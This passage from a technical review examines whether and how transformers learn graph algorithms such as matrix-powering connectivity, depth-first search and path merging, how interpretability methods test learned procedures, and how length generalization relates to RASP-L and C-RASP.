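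The theorem about individual graphs confirms this for two cases. A connected graph with a diameter above 3ᴸ always pushes the weight on J up. A disconnected graph within capacity pushes it down if the false connections outweigh the remaining rewards. But the first case is rare in the experiment on 20-node graphs. These graphs have so few edges that about four nodes in an average graph have no neighbours, and hardly any of the training graphs are connected. The pressure towards the degree rule must come mostly from long paths inside one part of a disconnected graph. There the formula contains both terms, and the theorem doesn't determine which is larger. The explanation is still plausible for these models, but the experiments with different training graphs support it better than the theorem does.

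### Choosing the training graphs

If distant pairs are the cause, removing them should help. Ye and colleagues trained the one-layer model again using only graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the largest it can handle. The I part then made up nearly 100 per cent of the weights, measured by their squared size, and the J part stayed small throughout training.

The remedy also worked on standard transformers, which the theory doesn't cover. A two-layer model like the one that had failed on the two chains learned to handle them when its training graphs had diameters of at most 9. It also did better on the two cliques. Only the selection of training graphs had changed, while the architecture, graph size and correctness of the labels stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the first model failed because of its data and not because it couldn't represent a solution.

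When Ye and colleagues mixed a few graphs beyond the model's capacity into the training data, the model kept some weight on J. It still got every test graph of two chains right, as long as the I part made up more than roughly 90 per cent of the weights. They infer that some share of distant pairs is tolerable, but don't derive how large it can be.

Training graphs can also be too small. One-layer models trained on graphs with a diameter of at most 2 handled short chains but failed on slightly longer ones that were still within the models' capacity. Models trained on diameters of up to 4 struggled with both lengths, and a limit of 3 gave the best overall results.

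The simplified model suggests a reason for the failure with small graphs. To connect nodes three steps apart, the model has to compare neighbours with neighbours, which produces A². To connect nodes two steps apart, it only has to attend to direct neighbours and collect their neighbours, so training graphs with a diameter of 2 never require that comparison. Shaw and colleagues check for the same problem when they remove the parts of a compiled program that the training examples never use.

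The same point may explain why adding layers didn't fix the original models. Three layers have a capacity of 27, and a graph with 20 nodes can't have a diameter above 19. None of the training graphs exceeds capacity, which should reduce the need for the degree rule, but none reaches it either. Ye and colleagues conclude that extra depth doesn't by itself lead to the algorithm, and that the range of distances in the training graphs has to match the number of layers.

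### What the theorem takes for granted

According to the main theorem, training removes the J part entirely. The theorem assumes the disentangled architecture, which has no softmax or feed-forward networks and whose state doubles in width at each layer. The weights must be nonnegative and have the form a·I + b·J from the start. The training procedure sets negative weights to zero, adds a small penalty for large weights, and uses the loss averaged over all random graphs instead of a finite sample.

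The argument depends mainly on an assumption about the formula above. At the weights where training settles, the penalty for false connections must exceed the reward from connected pairs. This depends on the final weights as well as the data, so nobody can check it from the training graphs alone. The theorem describes what happens if the assumption holds, and the experiments show that it often does when the graphs are within capacity.

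The proof also has a gap at the end. Ye and colleagues state that a model without the J part reaches its full capacity of 3ᴸ, but the lemma they cite shows only that such a model never connects nodes more than 3ᴸ steps apart. It doesn't show that every pair within that limit gets a positive score. The models trained on small graphs show that a trained model can fall short of that limit.

The input also makes the task easier, because each row of the adjacency matrix lists all the neighbours of one node, while a language model would have to collect them from a list of edges. The size of the weight matrix depends on the number of nodes, so a model trained on 20-node graphs can't take a graph with 21 nodes as input.

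The labels also help. For each 20-node training graph, the model receives the correct answer for all 190 pairs of nodes, so it can learn from pairs two steps apart before it can handle pairs nine steps apart. In the cycle task of Abbe and colleagues, the model receives only one label per graph. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the labels for nearby pairs are probably one reason gradient training found the connectivity algorithm in the first experiment and not in the second.

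### Depth-first search in two layers

Matrix powering handles all pairs of nodes at once. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) instead study a transformer that explores a graph one node at a time. The edges are directed, so an edge from a to b can't be used to go from b to a. The prompt lists the edges, the target and the starting node. The model then performs depth-first search in its chain of thought, writing each move as a token, including every step back from a dead end.

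They prove that two layers are enough, and that a single layer would have to be much larger. They measure size as the number of heads times the width times the precision in bits. For graphs with N nodes and many edges, one layer needs a size of order N², while their two-layer construction needs order N log N. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is a million compared with about ten thousand. The construction reduces how much information a layer passes to one position, but not the number of parameters, because it still uses N × N matrices.

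The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the token for the end of an edge also records where the edge starts, and each token in the search records the previous node. Two heads in the second layer each contribute to the choice of the next move.

- The forward head gives a vote of, say, 2 to every node that the current node has an edge to. It also subtracts 2 from a node for each time the node appears in the search so far.
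- The backtracking head gives a vote of 1 to the node from which the search first entered the current one. Trips to other nodes and back cancel out.

The model sets negative totals in each head to 0, adds the two heads' totals for each node and moves to the node with the highest sum. For example, the search for t might start at a in a graph with edges a→b, a→c, b→d and c→t.

| Search so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next move |
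|---|---|---|---|
| a | b: 2, c: 2 | none | b (c is equally valid) |
| a, b | d: 2 | a: 1 | d |
| a, b, d | none | b: 1 | b |
| a, b, d, b | d: 2 − 2 = 0 | a: 1 | a |
| a, b, d, b, a | b: 2 − 4, set to 0; c: 2 | none | c |
| a, b, d, b, a, c | t: 2 | a: 1 | t |

The search backtracks only when there is no unvisited node to move to. Ma and Sojoudi prove that this rule gives a valid move at every point of every search on N nodes.

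Additional layers let the model look ahead before it selects a move. With k layers, it can determine whether a move leads towards a target at most 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps away, which is two steps for three layers and nine for six. The construction uses attention in both directions and checks only whether the target is within range, so the model may still take a longer route than necessary.

### Learning the votes by gradient descent

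Ma and Sojoudi then ask whether training finds these votes. They fix the first layer and most of the second, and train only the matrices that determine what the two heads attend to. With 16 nodes, these matrices contain 1,024 numbers.

All the training graphs have the same shape. The starting node leads through two others to a hub, the hub has edges to several dead ends, and the target has no edges. The training trace enters the hub, visits each dead end in turn, returning to the hub after each one, and then leaves the way it came. Every relabelling of the nodes is equally likely in training.

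The theorem is about gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. From suitable starting weights, the model's loss on valid search moves tends to zero for every directed graph with N nodes and every valid search on it. No finite test could give this worst-case guarantee. Once the loss is small enough, the model's top-ranked move is always a correct step of depth-first search. Since the model's output consists of these steps, the theorem guarantees both that the model is fully correct on graphs of that size and that it takes the steps of the algorithm.

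Training on one shape of graph is enough, again because of symmetry. The training data are symmetric across nodes, so if each of the four trained matrices starts with one value on its diagonal and one everywhere else, it keeps that pattern. Eight numbers then describe the whole model. They can encode only general rules, such as how strongly to vote for a neighbour or how much to subtract for a visited node, and not the shape of the training graph. Training has to get the order of these votes right, and the traces from the hub are enough for that.

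As the training time t increases, the forward votes grow like 2 ln t and the backtracking vote grows like ln t. With enough training, the model therefore moves forward whenever there is a new node to visit.

### What the experiments add

The experiments used 16 nodes, a hub with eight dead ends and 10 million training steps. Ma and Sojoudi trained the full matrices on 128 random relabellings per step, so the exact symmetry in the theorem no longer held. Some matrices moved far from the symmetric form early on but later returned to it, and the votes grew at almost exactly the predicted rates. This suggests the result doesn't depend on averaging over every relabelling.

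The test set had 64,325 search positions from about 300 graphs, most of them random and many with cycles that the training graph lacks. The model chose a valid move in most positions after about 800 training steps, and in all of them after about 400,000. Nearly all of the delay came from positions where the current node has an unvisited neighbour but also an edge back to the node the search came from.

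The final votes show why this is difficult. An unvisited neighbour gets about 22, a visited node loses about 17 each time it appears, and the node on the way back gets about 14. If there is an edge to the node on the way back, that node also gets 22 − 17 = 5 from the forward head, for a total of 19. The model moves forward because the unvisited neighbour's 22 is higher, but earlier in training the node on the way back had the higher total.

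The training graph has no two-way edges, so a perfect score on the training shape would not have revealed the problem. After 2,000 steps, the model followed every training trace correctly but failed on about 9 per cent of the test positions. In this case, further training on the same data eventually corrected the error. Whether P3 holds can therefore depend on how long training lasts.

Whether training finds the algorithm can also depend on the starting weights, even when the data are the same and the model has weights available that implement depth-first search. The theorem requires two of the matrices to start with slightly larger values on their diagonals. If all entries start out equal and the software uses one common convention for the derivative of ReLU at zero, the backtracking vote stays at exactly zero and the model never learns to return from a dead end. In practice, rounding errors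 or random sampling were enough to move the vote away from zero.

### What the search traces contribute

Training succeeds here largely because of the traces. Every training example contains returns from dead ends, and the loss covers each of them. A collection of direct paths to the target would contain no returns, so the backtracking head would have nothing to learn from. Someone also has to run depth-first search to produce the traces, just as someone has to supply the worked steps in the theorems of Wies and colleagues and of Malach.

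They also remove the difficulty of the path-star task, where the model has to work back from the goal before it writes its first move. In a depth-first search, any unvisited neighbour is a valid next move. The model may enter the wrong arm, reach its end and come back, which makes the output longer. But each move depends on the edges at the current node and the record of the search so far, so the model doesn't have to learn a long chain of reasoning in a single pass.

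Ma and Sojoudi name the symmetric curriculum and the fixed first layer as the main limits of their result. Copying from the previous token is simple, and other work has studied how transformers learn it. But they don't show that both layers would emerge together, or that training on an ordinary mixture of graphs would lead to the same votes. They have published their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check each step, so the remaining doubt is how closely the assumptions resemble ordinary training.

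### P3 with conditions attached

The deeper models of Ye and colleagues are a clear counterexample to P3 as first written. They show that sufficient depth and consistent data don't guarantee that training finds the connectivity algorithm. In the simplified architecture, a three-layer model can have weights that are correct for every 20-node graph, and all the training labels agreed with the algorithm, but the trained models still failed on two chains.

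The evidence supports a narrower version of P3. For connectivity from an adjacency matrix, gradient training can find matrix powering if nearly all the training graphs are within the model's capacity and some reach its limit. A theorem supports this, though it makes a strong assumption about the end of training, and so do experiments in which changing only the selection of graphs changed what the model learned. For depth-first search, training provably finds the right attention weights in the second layer if the first layer is already in place, the data contain complete and symmetric search traces, and training starts in the right region and lasts long enough.

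These conditions involve both the model's depth and the content of the data, so neither the architecture nor the dataset alone determines whether the model will learn the algorithm. They were easy to meet in the connectivity experiments, because anyone who can label every pair of nodes can also compute each graph's diameter and discard the graphs whose diameter exceeds 3ᴸ. For a language model trained on text, nobody knows the corresponding limit for most tasks, or which documents exceed it.

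## What attention inside trained models computes

Ye and colleagues could tell matrix powering from the degree rule by reading a weight matrix, because simplifying the transformer left only two numbers in each block. An ordinary transformer also has softmax and feed-forward networks, and each layer works on the mixed output of earlier layers, so its weights are much harder to interpret. To find out whether such a model follows the steps of a particular algorithm, researchers study the attention weights and vectors it produces on particular inputs, and in the better experiments they also change these values.

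### Methods for looking inside a model

The simplest way to study an attention head is to draw its attention map, a grid that shows how much weight each position gives to every other position on a given input. The map shows where the head takes its information from.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal vectors while the model's own weights stay fixed. It might predict which edge a token belongs to. If the probe works on new inputs, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. For instance, a vector that identifies a node's label also lets a probe predict whether the label is an even number, even though that is irrelevant to finding a path.

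Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing it, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero, and measuring how the answers change. One weakness is that the answers can get worse even if the head contributed nothing specific to the task, because later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training.

Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output on another input instead. Suppose the correct next node is r in one graph and r′ in another. The experimenter runs the model on the first graph, inserts one head's output from the second, and measures

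score(r) − score(r′).

If the difference falls from 6 to −2, the head's output carries information that decides between the two nodes.

Causal scrubbing tests a more specific hypothesis. The experimenter swaps a component's output only between inputs on which it should mean the same thing according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should do no harm. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, measure the share of performance that survives as

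(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where the three losses are those of the altered model, of a model that guesses uniformly, and of the original model. With losses of 0.3, 2.1 and 0.1, the share is 90 per cent. A high share means that whatever else differed between the swapped inputs hardly mattered to the answer, at least on the inputs tested.

### Why an attention map is weak evidence

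An attention map shows where information comes from, but not what the head copies or whether later layers use it. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other positions, so a head that attends to the token "7" may be copying something unrelated to node 7.

A token that receives little attention can look irrelevant on an attention map and still matter. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that a token sometimes attends strongly to every token except one, and that the information comes from that one. This is possible because an average can reveal what is missing from it. For example, if five tokens have different one-hot codes and a head averages four of them, the result is 1/4 in four places and 0 in the fifth, which identifies the token left out.

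An attention map can also look the same whether or not the model solves the task. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small transformers on star graphs, where the model has to find the first node of the arm that leads to the goal. They measured how much of the attention on edges went to the correct arm. With three or more arms, this share was well above an even split in the models that solved the task and close to an even split in those that failed. But with two arms, it was about one half in both cases. They suggest that the successful model may follow one arm and, if that arm doesn't reach the goal, choose the other by elimination. It could then solve the task without concentrating its attention on the correct arm.

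### Multi-hop lookups

Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with about log₂ k layers can follow a chain of k lookups in a string, and found that trained models needed the same depth. They then compared attention in the trained models with attention in the proof's construction.

For each number of hops j, they drew an ideal attention map in which every position attends only to the position j hops back. They scored the overlap between this map and each head's actual map from 0 to 1. A head that gives a share w of its attention to the position j hops back and spreads the rest thinly scores about w.

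The clearest example is a six-layer model that had to follow 16 hops. One head in its first layer attended to the previous token, as in the proof. The table gives the closest match for each head that Sanford and colleagues showed from the other layers.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops back in the proof | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Hops back in the trained model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

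The two rows differ more than Sanford and colleagues' phrase "remarkably close correspondence" suggests, but the trained model could still be doubling its reach. If a position eight hops back already holds the result of its own eight-hop lookup, copying that result completes 16 hops. Exact doubling would then need attention to go back 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops, and only layer 5 would depart from this pattern. Each layer has four heads, so another head in layer 5 may go back the required number of hops. In a four-layer model following four hops, heads go back 1, 1 and 2 hops on average over ten inputs, which fits the pattern exactly.

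The match also disappeared when a model failed. On 16 hops, the four-layer model got 61 per cent of tokens wrong, and none of its heads after the second layer strongly matched any number of hops. This is still only a correlation, because the comparison didn't test whether changing the attention changed the answers. Sanford and colleagues call the six-layer example "not conclusive".

The amount of training data affected which procedure the model learned. With 3,000 training examples, the models were almost as accurate as those that received new examples throughout training. With 1,000, most models overfitted, and none of those examined learned the doubling procedure. A six-layer model still did fairly well on three hops, apparently by going back one hop in each of layers 4, 5 and 6. The same architecture can represent doubling.

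### Backward chaining in trees

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their hypothesis by intervening on the model as well as looking at its attention. They trained a six-layer decoder with one attention head per layer on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 nodes. Given a shuffled list of a tree's edges, the goal (a node with no children) and the root, the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

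Suppose a tree contains the edges s→a, s→b, a→c, a→d and c→g, and the model has to get from s to g. The proposed procedure starts at the goal and goes up one level per layer:

- Layer 1 copies the start of each edge to the token for its end, and copies the goal g to the last position.
- Layer 2 finds the edge that ends at g and copies its start, c, to the last position.
- Layer 3 finds the edge that ends at c and copies a.
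- Layer 4 finds the edge that ends at a and copies s.

The climb has now reached the current node through node a, so the model outputs a. Brinkmann and colleagues call this procedure backward chaining. The first of the model's six layers only prepares the edges, so the model can climb at most five levels.

Probes support the account of the first layer. A probe's F1 score is 1 when it finds every correct item and nothing else. The F1 score for identifying the whole edge from the token at its end rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. The score for identifying the goal from the tokens of the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

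Brinkmann and colleagues then tested the climb with causal scrubbing. If layer 3 only supplies the node two levels above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node there should not affect performance, however much the trees differ elsewhere. They made the corresponding swap for each layer, and the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is strong evidence that the model takes the same steps as the algorithm, though it covers only those paths and one trained model. They also restricted the analysis to edge lists ordered from the bottom of the tree to the top, although training used shuffled lists.

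On longer paths, the same swaps in the last two layers made the model confidently wrong, so those heads must have another role there. Part of the explanation is that the model climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions no longer needed for anything else, such as commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these positions with those from another tree, the answers didn't change for goals up to four steps away and hardly changed for goals five steps away, but the effect was large for goals farther away.

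The model also has a fallback rule. The last two heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of the node it leaves and lowers the score of the node it enters. This raises the score of a child of the current node if it has children of its own, but not if it is a dead end. The rule is sound when the goal is distant, because the next node on the path can't be a dead end. But if both children have children, the rule doesn't identify which one leads to the goal. The evidence for this rule comes from probes and from how the heads affect the scores, so it is weaker than the evidence for backward chaining.

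*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent (2025)* gives a theoretical construction of the weights for a one-layer transformer that also climbs from the goal to the root. This transformer writes each node as a token instead of using another layer for each step.

### Path merging in directed graphs

Saparov and colleagues studied directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents and several paths can lead to the goal. The model had to predict the next node on a path from the start to the goal. It had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could attend to the whole input. Training used 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes.

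Performance again depended heavily on the choice of training graphs. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to search further. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set, with equal numbers of searches of each length up to 20 steps and no clues that would make search unnecessary. The model trained on this set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

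To find out how it worked, they reconstructed the computation on individual inputs:

1. They set each attention weight in the last layer to zero, or to the largest value in its row, and marked it as important if the score of the model's answer fell by more than a threshold.
2. They worked back through the earlier layers, looking for weights whose alteration changed either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
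3. For each important weight, they changed node labels and positions in the input to find out which ones the match between the two tokens depended on.
4. They linked the results into a diagram of how information reaches the answer.

The diagrams suggest a method called path merging. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, attention copies information from node 3 to node 1, which adds node 5 to node 1's set. The model does this for all nodes at once. Since both sets may already cover several steps, the distance covered can double with each layer, as in repeated squaring. The method also works backwards, with each node's vector storing the nodes that can reach it.

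Saparov and colleagues applied the analysis to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each search length. They counted an input as explained if unbroken chains of merges carried information to the final answer from every node on the path. Path merging explained almost all the inputs for the trained models but not for an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network is an important control because a flexible method might find the expected pattern in any network.

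This evidence is stronger than an attention map because it depends on how the model responds to changes in attention and inputs. But the test doesn't require that the merges alone be enough to produce the answer, and it discards attention operations that fit neither merging nor copying from nodes reachable from the start or goal. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

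The trained model merges less efficiently than the ideal algorithm, often combining smaller sets than those available at a given layer. Six layers are more than enough for 20 steps if the reach doubles with each layer, so training didn't require the largest possible merges. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

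### Why larger graphs are harder to learn

The same researchers trained eight-layer models on graphs of different maximum sizes, with 14 random starts for each size and 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that succeeded, reaching 99.5 per cent accuracy in training, fell towards zero as the graphs got larger.

On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an intermediate plateau in the loss sooner, but model size had no clear relation to how much training was needed to get past the plateau and learn the task. Lack of depth probably doesn't explain this, since five doublings cover every possible path in a graph with 31 nodes.

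Saparov and colleagues also tried two forms of chain of thought. In one, the model continued a depth-first search, predicting one move at a time. In the other, it repeatedly chose a visited node with an unvisited child and then named that child. The depth-first task was easier, and three-layer models learned it at every size tested. Both tasks became harder on larger graphs. In the depth-first task, larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation.

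This doesn't contradict Ma and Sojoudi's theorem that training can find depth-first search. Their theorem holds for a given number of nodes and a first layer fixed in advance, while Saparov and colleagues measured how much harder a whole model becomes to train as the graph grows.

Saparov and colleagues conclude from these results that future transformers won't learn robust search by standard training. The experiments show only that the amount of training needed rises quickly for small models trained from scratch, and that making those models somewhat larger doesn't prevent this. A run that failed after 236 million examples might have succeeded with more. Saparov and colleagues concede that much larger models, or models trained on graphs of gradually increasing difficulty, might behave differently.

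Xu and colleagues tested training without easier searches. They trained each model on stars with arms of a single length and asked only for the first node of the correct arm. An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task for most numbers of arms when each arm had three nodes after the centre, but failed when each had four or more nodes. Adding layers, width or heads didn't raise this limit. The model's success with short arms contradicts Bachmann and Nagarajan's report of complete failure on the path-star task.

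The models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is equivalent to guessing an arm, and some then learned to find the right one. When longer arms caused a failure, the model had learned the first step and then memorized the training graphs. With ten arms, the model failed to learn even the first step.

Xu and colleagues argue that mixed search lengths explain why Saparov and colleagues' models could learn much longer searches. A model can learn short searches first and then repeat the same operation for longer ones. Brinkmann and colleagues' random trees also contain goals at many distances, which may be why their model learned to work back from the goal. If so, the easier examples provide a training signal for each additional step, much as labels for nearby pairs of nodes did in the connectivity experiments.

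Xu and colleagues trained large pretrained language models to write out the search backwards from the goal. After only 20 training updates, the models solved star graphs that required 20 steps, so chain of thought can remove the difficulty for some models and graphs. But a star has only one branching point, and the models already had extensive training, so the result doesn't refute the scaling failure on more complicated graphs.

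### Shortest paths from distances between edges

A model can also be very accurate without using anything like a textbook search algorithm. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer decoders to write shortest paths in undirected graphs with three to ten nodes. About a million examples were enough for the model to reach 99.42 per cent accuracy on graphs it hadn't seen. One-layer models couldn't learn the task.

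Cohen and colleagues found that one head in the model's second layer attended mainly to edges that touch the current node, and another to edges that touch the goal. This suggested that the model compares the two groups and moves along the edge that seems closest to the goal. They found no evidence that it uses a standard shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm.

To find out how it might judge closeness, they looked at the vectors that represent edges after the first layer. They compared these with coordinates from spectral graph theory, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix to describe a graph's shape. The relevant graph here is the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two of these nodes are joined if the original edges share an endpoint. With D as the diagonal matrix of the line graph's degrees and B as its adjacency matrix, the normalized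 Laplacian is

D^(−1/2) (D − B) D^(−1/2).

The eigenvectors with small nonzero eigenvalues tend to give similar coordinates to nodes that are close together. In the line graph, each node represents an edge of the original graph.

For example, take five nodes in a row, d–s–a–b–t, with the path running from s to t. Up to a common scale, the eigenvector for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue assigns these coordinates to the four edges:

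| Edge | d–s | s–a | a–b | b–t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

The edge at the goal has coordinate −1.00. From s, the edge to d is 2.00 away from that coordinate and the edge to a is 1.71 away, so the method moves to a. From a, it moves to b along an edge that is 0.29 away. From b, the edge to t is the goal edge itself. The method finds the path without listing reachable nodes or tracking visited ones.

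Cohen and colleagues wrote a program for this method, which they call Spectral Line Navigation. It found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of test cases. In the models with one, two and four heads, distances between the edge vectors had a similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 with distances between the spectral coordinates, where 1 is a perfect match.

They also used the method to predict how large the model's vectors had to be. A graph with ten nodes can have 45 edges, so they expected the model to need vectors with more than 45 entries to represent the whole matrix. Models with 64 entries learned the task and models with 32 didn't. The 32 entries were enough when the graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but the model failed again at 35 edges.

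This evidence makes the spectral account plausible but doesn't establish it. Any model that stored the distances between edges would probably show some correlation with the spectral coordinates, however it computed those distances. The eight-head model had the weakest match, at 0.83, although accuracy tended to rise with the number of heads. The prediction about vector size is also less specific than it looks. Four coordinates gave the best match in the models with one, two and four heads, and the program needed only one for about 80 per cent of graphs, so it is unclear why the model would need to represent the whole matrix.

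The similar accuracy of the model and the program isn't much evidence either. Breadth-first search is always right, so its score is also within one percentage point of the model's. Cohen and colleagues also used more coordinates on graphs where one coordinate wasn't enough. If they chose the number by checking which gave the correct path, 99.32 per cent overstates what the program can do alone. Comparing which graphs the model and the program fail on, or swapping edge vectors that have the same spectral coordinates, would be better tests.

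The model's mistakes suggest that its method is approximate. They occurred mostly when many other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one, where small errors in estimated distance would matter. Cohen and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Khona and co-workers, who found a similar method based on distances between nodes in models trained on directed graphs.

A method based on coordinates can also be exact. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others (2025)* considers grid graphs. Each node in these graphs has coordinates, and u leads to v exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the matching coordinate of u. A model that had learned the coordinates of one fixed grid could answer every connectivity question by comparing the two nodes' coordinates, without searching.

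### Which procedures training finds

The four main studies found different procedures, and the quality of the evidence also differs.

| Study | Task | Procedure the evidence suggests | Relation to known algorithms | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues | multi-hop lookup | lookups that roughly double their reach | close to the construction in the proof | attention maps |
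| Brinkmann and colleagues | paths in trees | backward chaining, with a fallback rule | correct search up to five steps | probes and swapped activations |
| Saparov and colleagues | paths in directed graphs | merging sets of reachable nodes | similar to repeated squaring, with smaller merges | changes to attention and inputs |
| Cohen and colleagues | shortest paths | comparing distances between edges | an approximate spectral method | attention maps, correlations and a separate program |

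Training can therefore produce something close to the algorithm a theorist constructed, a different procedure that is correct within limits, or an approximation. High accuracy isn't enough to tell which one a model has learned. Brinkmann and colleagues' model scored only slightly higher than Cohen and colleagues', but it appears to follow edges back from the goal, while Cohen and colleagues' model appears to compare estimated distances.

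The models of Brinkmann and colleagues and of Saparov and colleagues both had six layers and one head per layer, yet they seem to rely on different searches, so depth alone probably doesn't explain the differences. Depth may still matter, because two layers leave little room for a long chain of steps, and Cohen and colleagues suggest further work on how depth relates to the algorithm. The two six-layer studies also differed in their graphs, amount of data and direction of attention, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Backward chaining may have been enough for most 16-node trees, while searches of up to 20 steps required the model to combine longer paths.

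More recent papers also disagree about how to describe such mechanisms. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing (2025)* identifies two main mechanisms across several graph tasks, token merging and structural memorization, and reports that their role varies with the task and model size. *GraphGhost (2025)* traces the computation of a five-layer path-finding model and attributes the model's choices to associations between tokens rather than to explicit logical structures.

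That description is compatible with backward chaining. A head that finds an earlier copy of c and retrieves the a stored with it is using an association between tokens and also taking one correct step up the tree. The step is part of an algorithm if the next layer uses its result correctly regardless of what the rest of the tree looks like. Researchers can establish this by swapping activations between different trees, at least for the trees and path lengths they test, but not by looking at attention maps.

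## Whether a learned procedure works on longer inputs

Swapping activations takes a lot of work for each model. Most researchers use a simpler test based only on the model's answers. They train a model on short inputs and check whether it stays correct on longer ones, an ability called length generalization.

### What the test shows and what it misses

Researchers usually test whether a model has learned an algorithm by checking for length generalization, which means correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. Such answers rule out a lookup table or any other rule that works only at the training lengths.

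In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use counting as a simple example. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. They trained a transformer on sequences of up to 50 numbers, with both ends between 0 and 155, and it then counted through 100 numbers almost perfectly. The model had seen every step in training, such as 120 to 121, but never so many in a row. When all the training sequences had the same length, the model didn't generalize at all.

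Length tests can mislead. For example, tests of addition on random numbers contain hardly any long carries, however many digits the numbers have. A carry passes through a column unchanged only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten when the numbers are random. It therefore passes through three columns in a row only about once in a thousand times.

Zhou and colleagues trained models on addition with an index hint, a letter in front of each digit that marks its place. The models generalized to longer random numbers whether they wrote the units digit or the leading digit first. On sums such as 381 + 619, where the carry runs through every column, the models that wrote the units digit first still generalized, but those that wrote the leading digit first failed completely. Adding more long carries to the training data fixed this.

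A model can also fail a test on longer inputs for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. If no training example reaches position 80, the learned encoding for that position keeps its random starting value. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing several examples into each window and shifting their positions. Even when a model passes, the test doesn't show which steps the model takes.

### The RASP-L conjecture

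Zhou and colleagues define a language called RASP-L to predict which tasks will generalize to longer inputs. It is a restricted version of RASP, the language whose programs translate into transformers, and it leaves out operations they expect to be hard to learn. Numbers must be small integers, and a program can compare two positions or move one step, but it can't divide a position by two. A network could learn to halve positions up to 20 without learning to halve position 50.

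They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs. This condition is meant to exclude shortcuts, such as the degree rule for connectivity.

Finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols all have short programs, and models trained on these tasks generalized to longer inputs. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training, and models also failed to copy longer strings with repeated symbols. A model can copy a string without repeats, such as "acdb", by finding the current symbol in the original and writing the one after it. In "ababa", the current symbol occurs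 several times, so the model has to keep track of its exact position.

The conjecture also predicted which format changes would help. Parity becomes a short program if the model writes a running result next to index hints. With this scratchpad, most models trained on more than 35 bits generalized to 50. Finding the most common symbol became harder with a scratchpad that required a longer program. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead changes the architecture so that the same layers repeat more often on harder problems, and reports better generalization than its baselines.

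These results support the conjecture as a rule of thumb, but why it works is less clear. Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because they expect large networks with random starting weights to mix many computations together. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, so nobody can prove that a task has no short program, and a failure to find one might only mean that the programmer missed it.

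### C-RASP and an idealized learner

C-RASP, the counting language that predicted training results well for Altabaa and colleagues, has an exact definition. This program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

- A(i) = the number of a's in positions 1 to i
- B(i) = the number of b's in positions 1 to i
- M(i) = true if B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i)

The answer is the value of M at the last position. For the string baaba, the program computes the following values.

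| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | b | a | a | b | a |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M | false | false | true | false | true |

A transformer can compare how many times different symbols have appeared because an attention head that spreads its weight evenly computes each symbol's share of the input so far. Comparing these shares gives the same answer as comparing the counts.

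A program can also count the positions where an earlier line is true. To check whether brackets balance, it can count the positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, and accept if that count is zero and the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. This program has depth two, because it counts the results of other counts.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, extend the language so that a program can also look a fixed distance back, or check whether a position is odd or even. They prove that the extended language still can't express parity, addition or copying arbitrary strings. For addition and copying, the proof splits the input in half. A program can carry over only a fixed number of counts from the first half, each about log N bits long, but copying N arbitrary symbols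 requires carrying over every symbol. A program in this language also can't report whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's was a b, although the task looks trivial.

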